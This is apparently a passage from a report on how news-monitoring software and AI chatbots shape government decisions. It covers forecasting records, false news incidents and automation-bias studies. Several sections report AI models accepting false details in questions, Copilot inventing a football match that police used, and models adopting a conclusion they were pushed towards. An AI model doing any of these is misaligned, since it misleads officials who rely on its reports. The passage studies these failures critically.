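Officials sometimes misremember a report and build the mistake into their question. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by changing one detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news. One question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate of how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed. The BBC had reported a 53% estimate, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

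The four models in this test answered between 88% and 96% of ordinary questions correctly. When the questions included a false detail, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5, which accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These questions were designed to mislead, so officials' ordinary mistakes would probably reduce accuracy less.

A test by NPR and NewsGuard in the summer of 2026 gave a better result. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had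 in fact shelled.

The two results are compatible. Journalists and fact-checkers had probably already corrected the well-known falsehoods, so a search would find the corrections, but nobody publishes a correction when an official privately confuses two think tanks.

### Which faults have shrunk

The BBC ran its own version of the broadcasters' test in December 2024, so its two rounds can be roughly compared. It marked 362 answers in the first and 237 in the second.

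| Serious fault, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second.

Models have also become much better at finding the day's news. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored in the low 80s in 2024 on a similar test built from weekly news quizzes. Broken links have become rare in reports from the leading models. But the assistants also refused fewer questions (0.5% in the broadcasters' study against 3% in the BBC's first round), which is an improvement only if they could answer those questions correctly.

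Models show less sign of improvement at citing pages that support their claims, and better models can do little about articles that the search can't reach. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably invent less and trace their claims to sources more accurately. Neither the CIA nor the State Department has published comparable figures for Osiris or Northstar.

### What the briefing leaves out

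The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the operation to raise the Bayesian, a sunken superyacht. The answer omitted the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work. Czech Radio found that Copilot had drawn on an article about a debate over China's exports but reported only one of the two opposing views. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy and did not mention the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay.

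Information can be lost at any step. The search may not return the article, the translation may lose a detail, or the model may cut a point to save space. Copilot had serious problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest. The same problem may affect briefings, since officials generally want them to be short.

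When a tool's search finds nothing, it can also draw false conclusions about what an outlet has published. RTP's journalists asked Perplexity why people hated Tesla, and it replied that RTP had no information on the subject, although RTP had published articles about it. In a worse case reported by GPB, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to 1tv.ge he had not. A ministry may take it as a signal if a neighbour's newspapers stop mentioning a disputed island, so it needs to know whether the coverage stopped or the search failed.

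The journalists caught these omissions because they already knew the stories. False records in a database are much easier to find. Suppose an agency has 10,000 protest records and reads the articles behind a random 200. If 40 are false, the agency can estimate that about 20% of all the records are false, give or take five or six percentage points, and adjust its totals. It can also check a sample of a briefing's sentences against the linked articles, but this won't reveal what the briefing omits.

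| Fault | What someone has to read to find it |
|---|---|
| False row | The linked article |
| Unsupported statement or faulty citation | The linked article |
| Lost attribution | The linked article, sometimes in the original language |
| Old news | The linked article and more recent ones |
| Merged reports | All the articles the search returned |
| Omission | All the articles the search returned, and those it missed |

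Suppose a search returns 300 articles and the briefing cites 12. An analyst can check the citations by reading those 12 articles, but checking for omissions requires reading the other 288 and then looking for articles the search missed.

Databases and language models both leave things out. A database's rules stay the same until someone changes the software, so one careful comparison shows roughly what it will miss next month. But a model's selection can change with the wording of the question, and no codebook lists what a briefing on a given subject must contain. Two experienced diplomats might disagree about whether a detail belonged in it.

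A table of events by province has a cell for every province. If a province's count falls from its usual 30 clashes a month to zero, an official can ask why. If a briefing doesn't mention the province, the official may not think to ask.

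## What can noisy records still tell a government?

When a province's count drops to zero, an official still has to decide whether to believe it. Defenders of automated monitoring accept that many individual records are wrong, but they argue that a government mostly wants totals, trends and rankings, which can be much more reliable than the records behind them. They add that human coders also make plenty of mistakes.

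### Software against Harvard students

The best-known evidence on human coders comes from King and Lowe's *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data* (2003). They tested the VRA Reader, a commercial program that read the first sentence of each Reuters story and sorted the event into one of 157 categories. They had no connection with its makers and knew of no earlier independent test of such a program.

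King and Lowe's main difficulty was finding enough rare events. The 45,000 events the program had coded from stories about the former Yugoslavia included 10,605 neutral comments but only 35 threats of military attack and four apologies. Anyone choosing stories at random would have read thousands of comments before finding an apology. King and Lowe therefore had the program sort the stories first, then took at most five sentences from each of its categories, plus 25 in which it had found an actor but no event. Eight graduate students checked and discussed the resulting 711 sentences until they agreed on the right category for each. Three Harvard undergraduates who had never done such work then coded the same sentences, using the program's written documentation.

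A sample chosen by the program's labels measures precision, the share of sentences with a given label that are labeled correctly. King and Lowe wanted recall, the share of each kind of event that the program labels correctly, and they used Bayes's theorem to calculate it from precision. Suppose the program labels 100 sentences as threats, 60 of them correctly, and labels 10,000 as comments, 100 of which are really threats. Its precision for threats is 60%, but its recall is 37.5%, because it found 60 of the 160 threats.

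| Measure | Program | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Right detailed category, all categories counting equally | 26% | 23% to 32% |
| Right detailed category, common ones counting more | 52% | 35% to 48% |
| Right broad category, common ones counting more | 65% | 53% to 70% |
| Recorded an event where there was one | 93% | 80% to 94% |
| Recorded nothing where there was no event | 23% | 92% to 100% |

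The program did about as well as the students on everything but the last row. The standard was low, though, since the students usually chose the wrong detailed category. Schrodt and Yonamine, who favour machine coding, concede that human accuracy in some of these tests was quite low. King and Lowe expected people to get worse over months of tedious work, whereas the program would give the same answer every time.

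The conversion from precision to recall also relies on very few sentences. Five neutral comments represented all 10,605, so one mistake among them would have counted as more than 2,000 mistakes.

King and Lowe assumed, without testing, that the program identified the actors correctly, because they thought this was much easier than choosing among 157 event categories. In the tests of language models described earlier, actors were much harder to identify than event types. The 2003 test also covered only one news agency, one region and one language, and it didn't check places or duplicates.

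The program's worst result, in the last row, was for sentences that reported no event. It recorded one anyway 77% of the time. King and Lowe thought this mattered little, because few sentences report no event and because the false events were no more likely to fall into hostile categories than friendly ones. By their argument, the false events add noise to the data without making the world look more or less violent than it is.

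### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Noise of this kind shrinks when an analyst averages over many records. If errors are random and independent, the typical error of an average is the typical error of one record divided by the square root of the number of records. Averaging does not reduce an error that always points the same way.

Suppose a country has 100 protests every week. The software's count is 30 too low every week because it doesn't collect newspapers in one regional language, and random error typically moves the count another 20 up or down.

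| Weeks averaged | Typical random error | Shortfall from the missing language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 |
| 25 | 4 | 30 |
| 100 | 2 | 30 |

After 100 weeks the official has a very steady but wrong figure of about 70 protests a week. A neighbouring country with 80 protests a week, all reported in languages the software can read, will look more turbulent.

Many of the faults described in earlier sections are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them. Software that wrongly records provincial strikes as happening in the capital does so every week, and an agency with no reporter in the north misses events there every week. Errors also have to be independent for averaging to help. If 120 websites reprint one mistaken story, averaging the 120 records doesn't correct it.

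Averaging also takes time. Someone studying ten years of relations between two states can average over months without losing much, but a crisis desk can't wait 25 weeks for a steady figure because the crisis will be over by then.

Schrodt, as a statistician, sees noise in such data and leaves the model to deal with it. He thinks a traditional analyst, used to reading reports, sees a wrong row and loses confidence in the whole dataset. He suggests that any political dataset, however expensive, would contain something to trouble some military officer. He considers the errors fairly harmless for describing trends if they are not excessive and if the user understands noise and can look up the records behind a total. A minister who sees only the graph would find the second condition hard to meet.

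### Do the databases agree with each other?

If the errors in two databases were small, their counts of protests in the same country should rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues, whose audit found many false and repeated protest records in GDELT, tested this by comparing GDELT and ICEWS with the Gold Standard Report, a list of Latin American protests that the non-profit MITRE Corporation had coded by hand from local and international news since 2011.

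| Comparison, protests in Latin America | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GDELT and the hand-coded list | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and the hand-coded list | 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | 0.317 |

A correlation of 0.222 means that GDELT's counts share only about 5% of their variation with the hand-coded ones. Even the two automated databases share only about 10% with each other. Wang and colleagues also compared both databases day by day with SPEED, a University of Illinois database that combines software with human coders. GDELT and SPEED recorded a protest on the same day 17.2% of the time, and ICEWS and SPEED 10.3% of the time.

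Part of the gap arises because MITRE's coders looked for local protests, while ICEWS was built mainly to record dealings between states and other large actors. But Wang and colleagues had allowed for that difference and still expected the counts to rise and fall together.

Agreement was better for weekly or monthly totals than for daily ones, as it should be if much of the error is random. It also improved when protests surged. Both GDELT and ICEWS clearly show the sharp rise in Venezuela's protests early in 2014. A random error of 20 hides the variation in a quiet month, when the true weekly number varies by five or ten, but a jump of 200 is still visible.

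This is good evidence that event data can show a large upheaval, its timing and roughly how long it lasted, but weaker evidence that officials would learn of an upheaval that way. Newspapers around the world covered the Venezuelan protests, so a foreign ministry could have noticed them without a database. The extra coverage may also explain some of the agreement between the two databases, since both drew on the press and would have recorded more events if journalists had simply written more. The databases also agreed better on countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil.

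Schrodt's comparison of ICEWS with the BBC-based dataset shows a similar pattern. The weekly counts matched best for Russia and China, with a correlation of 0.76, and most of the 50 best-matched pairs included one of those two countries. For pairs such as Mexico and Saudi Arabia, the correlation was about zero. The two datasets agreed most on public statements and appeals, and least on material conflict, meaning attacks and other hostile acts. An official can therefore trust a graph of statements between Russia and China more than a graph of clashes between two small states.

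### What 80% accuracy counts

Governments have paid for event data largely to forecast crises. According to slides from Parus Analytics, ICEWS cost $40 million from 2007 to 2011 and aimed to make forecasts six to 24 months ahead with 70% to 80% accuracy. Lockheed Martin has claimed accuracy of over 80%, which would put the finished system above that range.

*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system, in its early years, forecast five kinds of trouble each month for 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. Those 145 monthly forecasts included easy ones, such as whether New Zealand would have a rebellion.

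*Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* shows that high accuracy can mean little when crises are rare. Its model was usually more than 90% accurate across 25 countries and two two-year periods, but its precision and recall were too low for practical use. Crises occurred in about 6% of the half-months, so always predicting "no crisis" would have been about 94% accurate.

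Individual successes are no better as evidence. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from a US military communications association, reports that analysts using ICEWS forecast a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before its president's surprise impeachment in June 2012. Nobody can tell whether this was skill without a list of the other countries that had the same warning that month. The best-known failure is equally weak evidence. According to Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a WIRED article criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring, but the project covered only Asia at the time.

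### Predicting wars that have already started

*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) reports much fuller results for a worldwide model of civil conflict. Each month, the model calculated the probability of civil conflict in each country from the number of hostile events between the government and its opponents, and from slower-changing factors such as child mortality and the share of the population shut out of power.

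The test covered 2,067 country-months that had not been used to build the model, 286 of which had a conflict. With a cutoff of 50%, the model found 199 of the 286 and raised 33 false alarms, so 86% of its conflict predictions were correct. Its overall accuracy was 94%, against 86% for always predicting peace.

Most of the 286, however, were months of wars already under way. Only four conflicts began during the test, and the model gave these probabilities for the month before each one:

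| Country | Conflict began | Probability the month before |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 25% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 10% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.043% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.038% |

The model rated Syria's risk at about one in 2,600, although the government had been shooting protesters for months. This was probably because the model gave each country its own baseline, which is very low for a country with no recent civil war. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the model missed Libya, and they describe knowing what they got wrong as one benefit of forecasting.

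Predicting that each country would stay as it was the month before would have missed the same four beginnings of conflict, and otherwise failed only when a conflict ended. It would very probably have scored above 94%. Ward and colleagues chose not to run this comparison because such a rule can't explain why wars begin. That is a fair reason for a theorist, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for a forecasting system needs the comparison.

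The beginnings of wars are hard to predict from any source, not just news reports. Ward and colleagues also tested a famous 2003 model by James Fearon and David Laitin, which relies on facts such as income, population and mountainous terrain. With a cutoff of 10%, it caught 15 of the 40 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009 and raised 245 false alarms.

These results fit Schrodt's view that event data are good at showing which countries are unstable but have been poor at showing when trouble will start. Even noisy records are enough to tell Somalia from Switzerland. Researchers have spent decades looking for sequences of events that reliably come before a crisis, with little success, and Schrodt suspects that such sequences exist only in hindsight.

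He also reports, from a project he doesn't name, that models using only events did about as well as models using only economic and political indicators, and that combining the two added little. This suggests that a ministry could use event data as a faster substitute for the indicators, which usually come out once a year and which some governments publish late or not at all.

### Forecasts of coups

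The US government's Political Instability Task Force has paid for forecasts of irregular leadership changes, which are coups, revolts and other removals of a leader outside the normal rules. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) describe the six-month forecasts they have produced for it since 2014. During 2015 they issued a new forecast each month, within two weeks of the start of the six months it covered.

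On 8 May 2014, Beger and colleagues delivered a forecast for April to September that put Thailand among the five countries most at risk, along with Ukraine, Bosnia, Yemen and Egypt. The Thai army took power on 22 May, and the forecasters' blog, Predictive Heuristics, noted it the same day.

The forecast for the first half of 2015 did worse. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), a review of the team's predictions for Yemen, lists the top five as Burkina Faso, Egypt, Ukraine, India and Somalia. Yemen had dropped out of the top five just before Houthi rebels drove its president from the capital. The forecasters had also changed their models that year, partly to cope with the changing volume of ICEWS data, so a country's rank could change for reasons unrelated to its politics.

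The highest probability on the 2015 list, Burkina Faso's, was only 5.8%, but these events are very rare. Beger and colleagues counted 45 in up to 168 countries over 13 years, or about a 1% chance per country in any six months, so Burkina Faso's risk was nearly six times the average. Even so, if the probabilities are right, only about one in 17 countries with that score will lose its leader within six months.

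This is enough to decide which countries an analyst should read about, but far too little to justify evacuating an embassy. The Thai success also doesn't prove much by itself. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because five countries picked at random would have had about a 5% chance of including one with such a change, but anyone following the news that May could have put Thailand on a list.

### Does GDELT improve a forecast of deaths?

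VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project at Uppsala University, ran a competition that allowed a more direct test of what event data add. Teams forecast how deaths from armed conflict in African countries would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers supplied data that already included human-coded records of violence from ACLED and GED. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, used 653 of the organisers' variables and added 100 series made from GDELT. To limit GDELT's known faults, they kept only events from an article's lead paragraph and, in most of the series, counted each event once. They then used software to select the most useful predictors for each country.

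In a comparison using data from 2017 to 2019, forecasts made without GDELT were slightly better than those made with it, on all three measures of error and for every number of months ahead. Removing GDELT markedly improved the forecasts for Libya, Mali, Mozambique and Chad, and worsened them only for Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Niger.

Attinà and colleagues suggest that the way they weighted the events may partly explain the small loss of accuracy, which they would accept because the GDELT series help to explain a forecast. This is a weak defence, since a predictor that makes forecasts worse is poor evidence of what drives a conflict. The better defence is that GDELT had little to add once the model had ACLED and GED. The test can't show how useful GDELT would be to a government without human-coded data, but it suggests that a ministry with access to ACLED should use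 that first.

Among 12 forecasts, including one of "no change", the entry as a whole ranked fourth on the main error measure for 2017 to 2019, but seventh for the period that was still in the future when the competition's forecasts were made. A model can look better on past data than it will in use, even when its makers have kept the test data separate.

### Simple rules are hard to beat

VIEWS later ran a live challenge, with money from the German foreign ministry, to forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, explains that teams had to submit a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, not just one number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) lists the simple rules that the organisers set beside the entries:

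- Predict zero deaths everywhere.
- Predict the last known monthly figure, with some random variation around it.
- Treat the country's figures for the past 12 months as the range of possible outcomes.

These rules need no news monitoring beyond a count of deaths. They are hard to beat because most countries have no war in a given month, and those that do usually still have one the next month.

Language models have the same problem. Both of the 2024 models in Nemkova's test did worse than a simple statistical model, so an agency buying a newer tool should still ask the supplier how its forecasts compare with repeating last month's figure.

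Overall scores can also understate the value of a warning system. A forecast of "no change" never predicts a new war, so a model that catches a few may be worth having even if it makes more mistakes in total. Suppose 150 countries are at peace and three of them will be at war within a year. A system that flags 15 countries, including two of the three, makes 14 mistakes (13 false alarms and one missed war), while "no change" makes only three. But an analyst who reads closely about those 15 countries will be prepared for two of the wars. A government should therefore test a warning system only on countries that are currently at peace, and count both the wars it catches and the false alarms its analysts have to read about.

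### Fast first estimates

The ONS tried GDELT for a more modest use, counting the people whom disasters kill or affect. It concluded that GDELT would most likely not be a source of robust data, but that it might still help in a few situations. The ONS noted that official British mortality statistics are often unavailable until two years after an event, whereas GDELT updates every 15 minutes. Statisticians could publish an early estimate of a disaster's scale and correct it when the official figures arrive. GDELT might also pick up small disasters that only local papers report and that the main international disaster database omits, and it might supply estimates for places with little or no official data on deaths.

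The evidence for these uses was thin. When the ONS compared GDELT with the international database on British disasters in December 2015, the records matched on which events had happened and where. But the ONS had not yet managed to extract the numbers of deaths or people affected from GDELT, so it couldn't check the figures that an early estimate would need.

Early estimates for Britain are the safer use, because they can eventually be checked against official figures. A government could measure the usual error over several disasters and adjust the next estimate, which it can't do for a country without official figures. The ONS also found that GDELT over-represents Western media, and American media in particular, so it may have the fewest reports to count in places with no official data.

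## How do errors pass from the screen into a state decision?

An early estimate helps a government only if the people who act on it know that it is an estimate. Often they don't, because a figure usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it, and each of them shortens the description that comes with it.

### From alert to minister

Suppose a monitoring system counts 40 protests in a neighbouring country in March and 60 in April, and sends an alert. Random error typically moves a monthly count by about 15 either way, so it moves the difference between two months by about 21 (the square root of 15² + 15²). That is more than the rise of 20, so the true number of protests may not have changed.

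The analyst on duty writes that protests "appear to have risen by half". An editor fitting 12 countries into two pages cuts this to "protests are up 50%". The adviser who presents the briefing tells the minister that the neighbouring country looks unstable, and the minister postpones a trade visit.

| Stage | What the next person sees | What has dropped out | How to catch the error here |
|---|---|---|---|
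| Alert | 40 protests, then 60 | The usual size of random error | Open a sample of the records |
| Analyst's note | "Appear to have risen by half" | The two counts | Compare with another database or an embassy report |
| Briefing | "Up 50%" | The word "appear" and the links | Ask the analyst |
| Spoken advice | "Looks unstable" | The fact that the evidence is a count of protests | Ask what the judgement rests on |

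Everyone here acted fairly reasonably. The analyst could have read 20 of the articles in an hour, but had no sign that anything important depended on them. The minister had good reason to check the claim but no way to do so.

A polished display can hide the margin of error even earlier. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, warns that high-quality visuals can make intelligence look more certain than it is. Its author complains that US rules for analysts cover endnotes in great detail but hardly mention visual media, and wants agencies to build confidence levels into dashboards.

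A language model can do the analyst's and the editor's work in one step. This saves time but removes the note the adviser could have gone back to.

### One report that looks like five

Officials often guard against error by looking for a second source, which works only if that source is independent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a border clash happened, and an outlet is four times as likely to report a clash if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Five independent reports raise them to 1,024 to 1, which is close to certainty. If all five outlets copied one agency story, the official should stay at 80%.

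A government's monitoring tool, an embassy cable and a partner government's note may all rely on the same news agency story. If none of them mentions the agency by the time they reach a briefing, they can look like three independent sources. Analysts call this problem circular reporting. A language-model tool that searches internal files as well as the news can make it worse, because it may cite last week's briefing as evidence for this week's.

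Corrections also tend to spread less widely than the claims they correct. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, describes a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. A Google search returned the false story first, and copies of it outnumbered the denials further down the results. A tool that weighted every article equally would have favored the false story.

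### False quotations on a genuine website

The two best-known cases of officials acting on false media reports occurred in Qatar and Pakistan. Automated monitoring played no known part in either, but both show which checks might have helped.

On 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency published remarks that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had not made. Middle East Eye's *Qatar launches hacking probe as fake news row spreads across Gulf* reports that the remarks criticised Qatar's neighbours and defended Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas. Qatar quickly announced that hackers had broken into the agency's website. Reuters (2017) reported the same day that media in some other Gulf states were still carrying the quotations after the denial. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates blocked Qatari news outlets, including Al Jazeera. On 5 June those two countries, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic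 and trade ties with Qatar.

Qatar had denied the quotations 12 days before these governments cut ties, so it is doubtful that the quotations deceived them. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotations a pretext. *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017), from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence officials blamed the Emirates for the hack. The Emirati embassy in Washington called that report false, according to the Daily Mirror (2017), a Sri Lankan newspaper. If the US officials were right, the Emirates planted the quotations and then joined in punishing Qatar for them.

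The case is a better warning for governments outside the quarrel. An analyst in London or Delhi who checked the source that night would have found that it was Qatar's real state agency. Software that rates outlets by reliability would probably have given the story a high rating. An alert sent in the first few minutes might well have arrived before the denial. Waiting a few hours or calling Doha would have been more useful than any analysis of the text.

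### A threat from a former minister

On 20 December 2016, the website AWD News claimed in a headline that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. On 23 December, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered the next day that the man quoted, Moshe Ya'alon, had never said it.

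Asif had simple ways to catch the error. Ya'alon was no longer defence minister, having left office in May, according to IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel*. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, describes AWD News as a site known for publishing fake stories. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) adds that the story's first paragraph contradicted its headline. The story had been online for three days, so Asif's officials had time to ask Israel, directly or through another government, before he replied in public.

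Older event software might have caught part of this. The ICEWS actor list gave the dates each person held a job, so a record based on Ya'alon's name should not have treated him as a serving minister. But the headline used only the title "Israeli Defense Minister", which a program would match to the Israeli government, and the database would then have contained a nuclear threat from Israel to Pakistan.

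Asif's reply would have created a second, accurate record, of Pakistan threatening Israel. An analyst who looked up the exchange a month later would have found many reliable articles about Pakistan's threat. Those articles would have made the reported Israeli threat look more credible unless the analyst also read the denials.

### When a chatbot supplied the evidence

The best-documented case of an AI tool misleading a public body involves an English police force that was researching events abroad. In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, not attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which advises on risks at public events, accepted the recommendation.

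The force relied heavily on its account of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the key claims came from a query to Microsoft's Copilot, which an officer had used without authorisation. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Cooke, then the chief inspector of police in England and Wales, compared the force's written evidence with Dutch reports and interviews.

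| What West Midlands Police wrote | What the inspection found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Pro-Palestinian protesters apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and understood that Paris had used 5,000 for a different match |
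| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The claim about the river swaps attacker and victim, the same error that makes event records misleading. But it isn't clear that Copilot caused it. An officer told the inspectors that the West Ham match was "an AI hallucination", while the committee describes the claims about the fans' behaviour only as partly AI-generated. Guildford, the chief constable at the time, called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

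The invented match first appeared in a report of 24 October, eight days after the ban. A commander's letter to the advisory group on 10 October contained some Copilot material, but the police briefing on the day of the decision did not repeat the letter's errors. Cooke thinks the commanders would still have had those errors in mind. He concludes that the force had formed a view of the fans and gave too much weight to evidence that fitted it. Copilot therefore probably strengthened a conclusion the police had already reached, and this may be the most likely way for a chat tool to mislead a ministry.

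Several people could have caught the errors. Some of the report's material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help write the report. The advisory group asked for a clearer rationale but did not check the answer against the public record of events in Amsterdam. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police by video threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email, so nobody can now establish exactly what the police told him.

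Much of the correction came from outside the force. In November The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report, and the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. Guildford told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to say that the match had come from Copilot. He had not known this when he gave evidence, although others in the force had.

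A much more dangerous case is known mainly through unnamed sources. In September 2026, CNN reported that US military intelligence had received a false report in the spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode said that the military had made plans to intercept the ship, according to CNN as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war".

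Accounts differ on how much of the work the software did. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) calls the report AI-generated in its headline but AI-assisted in its summary. The report concerned a ship's cargo, so the case is better evidence about AI in military intelligence than about software that reads the foreign press.

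There is no public case of a media monitoring system leading a foreign ministry to a wrong decision. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because ministries seldom explain which sources informed a decision. It took a newspaper, an inspection and two parliamentary hearings to establish how a football match got into a police report.

### Who defers to a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public rather than officials. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could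 change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They suggest that people in the middle know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice question wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure deference rather than error.

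*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups took the same test. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These shares include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

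Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this, but the researchers can't prove it because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The 45% is probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept a correct answer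 in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

Ignoring a correct machine can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An agency that buys a better tool could therefore end up with more errors in its briefings. Suppose an old tool gets 20 claims in 100 wrong, and analysts, who distrust it, catch 16 of them. A new tool gets eight wrong, but analysts check less and catch two. The briefings now contain six errors instead of four.

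Aircraft recognition takes seconds, and the answer is visible in the picture. Checking a briefing can take hours, so these experiments may understate how often busy officials defer to a written summary. Evidence on language models comes from several smaller or less direct studies:

- *SmartBook*, a project to draft situation reports with AI, interviewed ten analysts with government and military experience. *SmartBook* (2023) reports that they did not hold the AI to a higher standard than a human colleague.
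- *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of answers that a model had worded confidently. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, the estimated chance that someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer was nearly 10%.
- *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts on telling real images from AI-generated ones. Training improved their judgement, but spotting a fake photograph is a different skill from spotting a false sentence in a briefing.

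As described earlier, terrorism experts accepted most of a model's suggestions about the country of an attack but far fewer about its exact location, so specialists don't simply accept whatever a model suggests. None of these studies measured how many errors working analysts catch in a flawed briefing, which is what a ministry would most like to know.

The model may also produce the conclusion the analyst expects. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave 14 leading models data with a known correct interpretation, then pushed them towards a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate without this pressure were often the most likely to adopt that conclusion. An official who asks a tool why a neighbour is preparing for war, rather than whether it is, may therefore get a well-argued case that it is. The official may then mistake this answer for independent evidence of what they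 already suspected.

### Does drafting count as thinking?

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff (2026) argues that earlier technology gave analysts more data or faster processing, but people still formed the judgements. Generative AI proposes hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds a narrative, so she calls it a "co-author of analytic reasoning". Pfaff is a researcher at the US National Intelligence University and writes in a personal capacity.

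AI influences analysts before there is a draft to check, because it affects how they frame a problem and which explanations they consider. An analyst who asks it for three explanations of a troop movement may evaluate all three carefully and never think of a fourth. Pfaff also expects analysts to give too much weight to confident prose and, when short of time, to accept it uncritically. Agencies may lose the conversations in which senior staff teach junior staff how to reason, and their analysts may drift towards the most common interpretation.

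She makes five recommendations:

1. Record what the AI contributed and what prompts the analyst used.
2. Require dissent and alternative analysis.
3. Use several models alongside human judgement.
4. Train analysts in the limits of AI.
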